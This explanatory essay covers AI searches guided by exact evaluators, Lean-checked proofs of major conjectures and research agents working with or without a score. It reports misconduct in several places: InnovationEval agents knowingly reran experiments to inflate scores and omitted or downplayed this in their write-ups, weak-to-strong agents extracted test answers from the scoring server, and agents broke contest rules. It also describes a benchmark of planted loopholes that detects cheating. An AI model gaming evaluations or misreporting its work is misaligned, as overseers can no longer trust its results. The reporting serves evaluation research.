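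Reviewers can also plant a loophole. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to a set of coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one, without relying on human inspection or judge models, both of which can miss cheating. The benchmark measures how readily an agent cheats, but it can't reveal a flaw that the evaluator's designers never noticed.

People still have to inspect the highest-scoring results, and on long agent runs they need automated tools to help. NIST, the US standards agency, used one to search transcripts for cheating and had people confirm each case it flagged. The agency warned that the tool could have missed some cases.

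People who inspect a surprising result need to know the problem well, because the result may be right. Mathematicians once asked AlphaEvolve to confirm which pairs of constants make an inequality about polynomials true. They believed they knew the full set, but AlphaEvolve could not rule out a thin strip of pairs outside it. When they examined its polynomials, they found they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions. They conjectured two stronger inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

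### What exact evaluators leave open

Noise and rounding don't affect an exact evaluator with correct code, so nobody needs to score the 512-point cap set again to rule out luck. But the property the evaluator measures may be a poor guide to what the researchers wanted, as in the sum-product problem, and the best-scoring object may be one they already know.

Sidorenko's conjecture says roughly that a completely uniform network contains the fewest copies of certain patterns for its number of edges. A counterexample would be a network with even fewer copies. The uniform network exactly meets the conjectured limit, so a search can get stuck on it. Mathematicians looking for a counterexample added a penalty for networks that were close to uniform, and they used a similar penalty against known constructions for a conjecture about the roots of polynomials. They found no counterexample to either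 conjecture. Such penalties could also make a search miss a real counterexample, since one might lie close to the familiar object.

A valid record may also be of little interest. On two versions of the arithmetic Kakeya problem, which concerns how much information different projections of a set can carry, AlphaEvolve improved one bound in the eighth decimal place and raised the other from 1.61226 to 1.668. The most useful discovery came when the mathematicians ran the search on hundreds of related cases and saw that the solutions resembled bell curves. This pattern had not counted toward the score, but it led them to a general theorem.

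## Is a proof checker an evaluator for all of mathematics?

AlphaEvolve searched for a counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture and found none, but only a proof can show that none exists. A program can check proofs written in a formal language, and in 2026 AI systems produced checked proofs of several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. However, a proof checker gives a search much less guidance than the scores in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do, and it covers only part of what mathematicians want from a proof, even though it looks like an exact evaluator for all of mathematics.

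### How a proof checker works

Lean is the proof checker that most mathematicians use, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. It is also a programming language. This short Lean program proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ)
    (hm : ∃ a : ℕ, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b : ℕ, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : ℕ, m + n = 2 * c := by
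  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement that if m is twice some whole number a, and n is twice some whole number b, then m + n is twice some whole number c. The rest is the proof. Its first two lines take a and b from the assumptions, and the last line gives a + b as the value of c. The command `omega`, which handles simple arithmetic, then automatically proves the remaining equation, m + n = 2 × (a + b).

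Commands like these, called tactics, write out the proof in much smaller steps. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against the rules of logic. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as the trusted component that every proof has to pass. If a bug in a tactic or a wrong guess by a language model produces an invalid step, the kernel rejects it, so nobody has to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

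A new proof can also use any theorem in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in it, from more than 700 contributors.

### A verdict instead of a score

Lean rejects a thousand-line proof with one unjustified step, just as it rejects a page of nonsense. It gives some feedback on unfinished proofs by listing the goals that remain after each tactic, but the list is a poor guide to whether the proof is getting closer to completion. In the example above, Lean allows a proof to propose 0 as the value of c. This leaves a single goal, just as proposing a + b does, but the goal is m + n = 0, which doesn't follow from the assumptions. A good step can also make the list longer, for instance by splitting a problem into cases. If there are 50 plausible tactics at each point and a proof takes 20 steps, there are about 10³⁴ sequences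 to try.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, guided its search with a neural network that proposed tactics for the current goals and estimated how many more steps a proof would take. A tree search tried the proposed tactics in Lean and spent more time on branches with better estimates. When a tactic split a goal into several parts, the search judged that branch by its hardest part, since the proof needed them all. The network trained on each finished proof, so Lean's checks of finished proofs gradually improved the network's estimates for unfinished ones. DeepMind had used the same approach in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself.

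This training needed a huge supply of problems, so a language model translated about a million into Lean, with several versions of each. The translations didn't have to be faithful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove whatever the Lean version stated. For especially hard problems, it also trained on variations of the problem while trying to solve it. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people translated them into Lean by hand. Some of its solutions took days, far longer than contestants get.

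Language models have since taken over most of this work. A model that reasons at length can plan a proof in ordinary language, break it into smaller results and drop an approach that looks hopeless before it writes any Lean. Some agents still use Lean throughout. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes one in which language models propose strategies and Lean verifies each step. The agent solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

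Other systems find a proof in ordinary language, then translate it into Lean. Translation used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days. When translation is this fast, systems no longer have to search for a proof in the formal language.

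### The blow-up of fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex spirals inwards, shrinking and speeding up until the flow breaks down, although its energy stays finite.

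On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI began giving all the open Millennium problems to groups of agents running a new internal model. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Early on, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out friction, and proved that their solutions can blow up without any outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It also used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

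A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof after 88 hours. Writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars.

The main strategy came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI and a rival team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, both relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa build a flow from an infinite series of layers, none of which blows up alone. Tao (2026) explains that the existing flow amplifies each small, rapidly varying layer exponentially, until that layer takes over and the next can begin. In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier results, the force driving the flow was too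 rough for the prize problem, and both AI-assisted teams found ways to make it smooth. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, again with heavy use of AI. They proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force.

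### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x, and the hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate grows only slightly faster than the square root of x.

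Computers had already checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but there are infinitely many zeros. Mathematicians also measured progress by the share of zeros they had proved to obey the hypothesis. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had raised this share from 41.6% to 67.2% during a failed attempt at the whole problem. The share resembles a graded score, but even 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because infinitely many exceptions could remain if they were rare enough.

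Alpöge worked with Claude for months. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he began in an easier setting and steered the search towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a key suggestion late in the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a comparison with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines, with no accompanying paper.

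### Was this well-structured search?

These proofs meet Simon's first criterion, a definite test with a mechanical way to apply it, about as well as anything could. Having such a test helped even when Lean wasn't used to find the proof. OpenAI could let thousands of agents work without anyone reading their attempts, because a checker would determine whether the final argument was correct. A reliable test also lets mathematicians publish proofs that few people could check by hand. Buckmaster and Alpöge held back one of their September results because its Lean verification had not finished (Computational Complexity, 2026).

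The test alone doesn't explain the success, though. The other open Millennium problems also ask for proofs that a program could check, and OpenAI's run did not solve them. The comparison isn't fair, because OpenAI moved agents away from those problems. But it moved them because people judged, without a score, that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes look the most promising.

The number of trials can't explain it either. If each attempted step took only ten tokens, the 130 billion tokens would cover 13 billion steps, which is not quite enough to try every sequence of six steps with 50 choices at each. The agents must have ruled out nearly all the possibilities without trying them. They also worked mainly in ordinary mathematics, with access to earlier research and the ability to run code, so the formal language defined the test but not the space they searched. Simon had expected that ingenious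 provers would have to leave the space in which a problem was posed.

An evaluator may have contributed earlier, during the models' training. If OpenAI and Anthropic used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the models learned some of the judgement that guided these searches from millions of mechanical checks, much as feedback from Lean improved AlphaProof's estimates. OpenAI's announcement gives no details of the training, so it is hard to tell how much such checks contributed.

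It's also hard to tell how new the models' ideas were. In the Navier–Stokes case, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already supplied the strategy. The Riemann hypothesis could be stronger evidence of new ideas, because mathematicians expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two fields. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes Tao saying this is part of why mathematicians prize the problem. But four days after the release, nobody had worked out which ideas in the 17 million lines were new.

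On balance, the results support the view that AI does well when a machine can check the answer. They count against the narrower view that it succeeds mainly by making many attempts and keeping those that score best.

### What a Lean check establishes

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. They are whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean.

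The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions for Alpöge's proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof. Two independent tools confirmed that its conclusion exactly matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers then accepted an exported copy of the proof, which they used so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

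Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI, also became public on 20 November. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems within hours, and mathematicians were still working through the draft days later.

The fourth question became more pressing in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Breitner had not seen an agent exploit such a bug without being asked, but he wanted to rule out the possibility. He supervised Claude as it wrote con-leche, a new checker with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) notes that this guarantee assumes set theory is consistent and doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language,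 which has a different compiler. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. Few other kinds of evaluator are as well protected against loopholes.

No kernel can answer the first question. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would soon find the mistake. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the checker will accept a proof of it. Rute (2025) warned of AI-written proofs with inconsistent assumptions placed before the theorem. Contradictory assumptions imply any conclusion, so the kernel would accept a proof of a meaningless theorem.

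The Riemann hypothesis had a trustworthy formal statement because people had written one before there was a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that added it to Mathlib. It reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary value there. The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes that point. A reader has to know both the mathematics and Lean to see that the condition is harmless.

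This statement takes three lines because Mathlib already contains the zeta function. Other statements are far longer. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeds. If the definitions had left out one of the groups, for example, the theorem would have been false. But the proof could still succeed if a mistake in the definitions made the theorem easier to prove.

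Sometimes the formal theorem is different from the paper's main theorem. Of 290 results that OpenAI released in October with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who read only that a result "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

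Faithfulness is even harder when mathematicians have to define a physical theory. Part of another Millennium problem is to prove that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use for the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions. Lean can verify that some object has a given list of properties, but people who know the physics have to judge whether those properties make it Yang–Mills theory.

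### Proof and understanding

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede ask in *After Math* (2026) whether AI could "solve" mathematics, as many people think it has solved chess and Go. A chess program needs only to win, and the rules of chess define winning. Lean's rules define a correct proof, but they give no reason to prefer one theorem to another. Judged only on correctness, a proof that 83 × 97 = 8051 is as good as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

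A correct proof may also explain very little. Li counts a checked proof as evidence that a result satisfies its formal constraints, which isn't necessarily an explanation. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that when Alpöge tried to produce a written version of his Riemann proof, it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take about a year and a half.

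Tao (2026) warned that AI solutions to important problems could even hold back a field. He gave the example of Navier–Stokes five days before OpenAI's announcement. Engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their simulations work, so the answer would make little practical difference to them. The problem was valuable mainly because work on it could lead to new methods. Tao feared that a solution generated mostly by AI would spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

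Competition affected how mathematicians learned of the September results. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent weeks rewriting their work, but they released it early after OpenAI learned of their progress. Buckmaster apologized that one of the three papers was "AI slop".

Still, solving a problem shows mathematicians which approach works, and a checked proof gives them something reliable to study and simplify. Proof checkers can also help people with their own research. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using Lean to improve his papers and explains how others can do the same with an AI subscription. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) think that a coordinated effort to formalize mathematics could greatly expand discovery,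 but they warn that rushing to formalize everything would probably cause lasting damage.

The work on fluids gives some support to this more hopeful view. By 20 November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a human-readable proof that the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranked that day's three results by how well people had "digested" them, with the Euler proof first and the Riemann proof last. Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas from the Riemann proof to take years.

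## How do research agents perform with a score and without one?

AI research includes some questions that come with a score and some that don't. An agent trying to make a language model train faster can time the training, so it gets a score after every experiment. An agent studying whether a model's personality breaks down into separate traits has no such number and must first decide what evidence would answer the question. Both kinds of work need the same coding skills and computers, which makes AI research the nearest thing to a controlled comparison.

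In 2026, agents beat human baselines on several scored problems and failed at two research questions that had no score. They also failed at a scored problem that required a new method, so the lack of a score can't be the only obstacle.

### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a small program called autoresearch. It has a coding agent improve the training of a small language model in a loop:

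1. A person writes instructions for the agent in a text file.
2. The agent chooses a change and edits the one file it may alter, which contains the model and its training code.
3. The program trains the model for five minutes.
4. Code that the agent may not alter measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The score is the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of that text, so lower is better.
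5. If the score has improved, the change stays and becomes part of the new baseline. If not, the loop restores the old version. Either way, the agent returns to step 2.

This loop is simpler than AlphaEvolve because it keeps one current version instead of a population. The fixed time limit makes very different changes comparable. A larger model may learn more from each example but gets through fewer in five minutes, and the score shows whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. The score is still a proxy, since a change that helps a small model trained for five minutes may not help a large one trained for weeks.

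Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy let an agent run for two days, during which it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster, so at least some of the gains carried over.

*Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, each running the loop for 100 rounds. They kept between 22% and 28% of their changes. Changes to a setting or combination of settings that the model had not touched before made up 37% of the attempts but produced 63% of the total improvement. Most models still drifted back to settings they had already tried. GPT-5.5 worked on the same settings as in the previous round in 64 of its 100 rounds, and once made 13 proposals in a row about the same settings. The models that explored more widely also tended to improve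 the score more, though six models are too few to establish the link.

### Agents against people on scored problems

Autoresearch doesn't include human competitors for comparison. For *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the evaluation group METR gave people and agents the same seven machine-learning problems, such as speeding up a kernel or predicting the results of larger training runs from smaller ones. Each participant received a working starting solution, a machine with one to six high-end graphics chips, and a way to score progress. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts.

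| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

Contestants could split their total time across several attempts, and only the best one counted. Most agent attempts scored close to zero, but the agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts and occasionally found a very good one. One agent wrote a kernel that beat those of all nine experts who tried that problem. The 2024 agents did best when time was short, but people made better use of extra hours.

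By 2026, agents could use much longer budgets. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. In one version, contestants may change only the optimizer (the rule for updating the model's parameters at each training step) and a few related settings. Whoever reaches a set level of accuracy in the fewest steps wins. Running time doesn't count, so an optimizer that makes each step slower can still win.

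In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents, Claude Code and Codex, made about 10,000 training runs on this problem over two weeks. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

People contributed a good deal to that result. The agents could read other contestants' entries, and Claude's winning program relied on a method that one contestant had published. Claude had stopped working before it found this method. The company restarted it, which led it to look at the entries again and find the method. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly just to check what an agent was doing, but also when an agent broke the contest's rules or got stuck on a single method.

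In August, Prime Intellect removed most of this help for a larger test, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It ran 18 models a total of 153 times. Each run used eight chips and had no internet access, and the longest lasted more than eight days. The agents started from 3,290 steps, though the human record had by then fallen to 2,600.

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
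|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from random starting points that it couldn't change. The average had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand claims. Even so, two runs by the same agent model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, so the table can't reliably rank agent models with similar results.

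Almost every model found the same winning ideas, and the gaps between them came mostly from how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped a whole family of methods after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that hurt when made separately but helped when combined, and one late retest saved it 31 steps.

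Other tests of the same kind have produced lower figures. Prime Intellect cites NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents given less than three days each recovered under 10% of five months of human progress.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Agents have beaten people by a much wider margin on an AI safety problem. If AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them, they will be trained by people who make mistakes the systems could have avoided. Researchers study this problem by training a language model on labels from a smaller one.

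The score is the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% with only the teacher's labels has recovered 15 of the 20 points in that gap, for a score of 0.75.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) compared human researchers with AI agents on data about which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. That took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

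The researchers had expected several of the agents' successful directions to fail. One method ranked training examples by how well the teacher's labels matched the larger model's own grouping of similar texts, and used only the top half. But people improved the search by giving each agent a different broad direction to start from. Without that, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and finished with a lower score.

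The human baseline was modest, since two people spent a week tuning existing methods, whereas the nine agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit any number of solutions to the scoring server, so the test data gradually came to serve as tuning data. Some agents found a way to extract the answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

Results on other data were mixed. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but not on coding. Wen's team tried a third method, which had scored 0.78, on a production-scale Claude model, but the improvement was only half a point and within the noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly, but they also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models. They believe the hard part of this kind of research is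 shifting from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting.

Some of those evaluations already exist. In a follow-up paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods against public benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The strongest methods reduced the misbehaviour significantly.

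### When the problem needs a new method

In one run of Prime Intellect's May experiment, every idea had to pass an added check that it was new and not a recombination of contest entries, published papers or the agents' own earlier results. The contest and the score stayed the same, but neither agent improved on the baseline. In August, when the agents had no contest entries to copy, the company again found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs. All the components of the winning methods resembled published ones.

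Older agents had the same difficulty. In 2025, *MLRC-Bench* tested agents on seven research competitions that required new methods, and the best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline score and the top human score.

Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, built a test around this difficulty called InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes the test, in which an agent must invent a technique for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text. Epoch chose a recent paper that the agents had not seen, on SDPO, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents started from a strong existing method and aimed to improve on it by as much as SDPO does.

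GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours (3,000 hours on one graphics chip) and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. But it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from rerunning nearly identical experiments and keeping the luckiest result. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and left out the reruns, the figure fell to 15%. That remaining gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

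Both models noted in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented the techniques as newer than they were, so a person would have to check every claim before using the work.

Epoch then tested two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose task was much easier because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also failed to match the published gains when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. Having the idea was therefore only part of the problem, since these models also struggled to make a known idea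 work.

InnovationEval is a hard test because it compares agents with a success chosen after the fact. Many people work on post-training, and Epoch picked a paper whose method had worked. A typical human researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched it either. The test is also based on only one paper so far.

The compute budget may matter too. In Prime Intellect's May experiment, training runs averaged about 1.4 GPU-hours, which let the agents make 10,000 of them. At that rate, 3,000 GPU-hours would allow about 2,100 runs, and far fewer if each took longer, so an agent would have to choose them more carefully. InnovationEval shows that having a score isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether agents would succeed with the same score and a much larger budget.

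### Research questions without a score

Most tests of research agents use a fixed score so that a program can do the grading. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, introduces an alternative called a shadow evaluation. An agent takes on the main question of an unpublished paper, so it can't find the paper's answer online. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the question, grade the result.

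The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The first is about whether changes to a language model's parameters can separate and control its personality traits. The second is about building an alarm that warns when a model for tables of data, such as TabPFN, is becoming less accurate on new data. The alarm has to work before anyone knows the right answers, and it must ignore harmless changes in the data.

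Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a model tools and lets it work for days. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, a budget for graphics chips and access to the web. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. They then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would:

| Criterion | Personality traits | Alarm for tabular models |
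|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Before the results were known, nine of eleven colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

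The later work was weaker, and Kirgis's team identified five recurring failures in the logs. The first was that the agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data and treated the outcome as decisive. In the second project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

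The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. Over fifteen rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems the human graders later found. In response, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. David Africa, who graded the first paper, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

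The third failure was that neither agent started again, though a person in this position might have. The agent on the first project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never tried a seventh, although it had more than four days left.

Fourth, the agents used their resources badly. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, even though they could check the balance at any time. Finally, they lost track of instructions as the days went on. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

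Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, in case OpenClaw had held the first model back. The new agent improved on the first by finding a real-world dataset to test on, but it also ran experiments too small to support a conclusion and contributed no new method. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for the final experiments and the writing.

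As far as the team could tell, the agents didn't misrepresent their experiments to make their papers look better. They started with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence went against them. Agents in InnovationEval knowingly inflated their results. This difference may have nothing to do with the score, because the models also differed, but having a score to maximize does give an agent a number to inflate.

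### What blind peer review measures

Other developers have tested their systems on open-ended research by submitting AI-written papers to conferences whose reviewers don't know who wrote them. Sakana AI submitted three papers by the second version of its AI Scientist to a workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. That year, Intology reported that a main conference on language technology had accepted a paper by its system, Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript.

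An acceptance is weaker evidence than it may seem. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so if it had chosen at random, three papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. NeurIPS has twice given the same papers to two separate committees. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Blind review does remove one bias of shadow evaluations, because reviewers can't mark a paper down for being AI-generated.

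*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes Sakana's latest system, which also had a paper accepted at a conference, though people helped with the research and made limited edits to the paper. Lange's team write that fully autonomous agents have a limited "ideation radius" and tend to chase small improvements. Even for open-ended research, their system starts by turning a person's research brief into a scored problem. One agent designs the experiment, and another writes a starting program and the evaluator. Further checks test the evaluator before the search begins. Agents then try different hypotheses in parallel, and a candidate replaces the current best only if it scores higher. The paper is written after the search.

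### Is the missing score to blame?

The scored tests and the shadow evaluations differ in more than the score. Speeding up NanoGPT was possible with known methods, while the two NeurIPS questions called for new ones. Sorting the results by both features gives a different picture:

| | Known methods can be enough | A new method is required |
|---|---|---|
| **With a score** | NanoGPT in May: 2,930 steps, human baseline 2,990 | NanoGPT with the novelty rule: no gain. InnovationEval: 15% of the paper's gains |
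| **Without a score** | Epoch's office tasks: 65% of the grading criteria met | Shadow evaluations: 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 |

The office tasks come from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which tested models on Epoch's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards Epoch expects of its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. In an earlier test by members of Kirgis's team, an agent with a similar set-up built and released an iPhone app on its own, a task that also required no new method.

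Agents did poorly in both cells of the right-hand column, so the demand for a new method seems to matter at least as much as the missing score. The novelty rule provides the cleanest comparison because it changed the demand without changing the score. The main evidence against this comes from the weak-to-strong agents, which had a score and produced methods that surprised specialists. However, those methods drew heavily on known techniques, and nobody required them to be new.

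Agents can fail even when the methods are known and the result can be tested. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research work in November. Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

The distinction between having a score and lacking one is also less sharp than it appears in the table. The agent that designed an alarm could measure how well it worked. One standard measure is the chance that an alarm ranks a harmful case above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agent's alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones. But the agent had to decide for itself which data to use and how good a result had to be, which people decide in advance for a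 scored benchmark. It decided badly, relying mostly on artificial data.

A score that is quick to obtain can also make up for poor judgement. In Prime Intellect's August test, the weaker models rejected ideas on thin evidence, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did. But a NanoGPT run can include hundreds of short experiments, each with a clear result, so an agent can reject several good ideas and still make progress. A research paper may depend on only one or two good ideas, and an agent that rejects them early has little left to work with.

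### How far to trust the shadow evaluations

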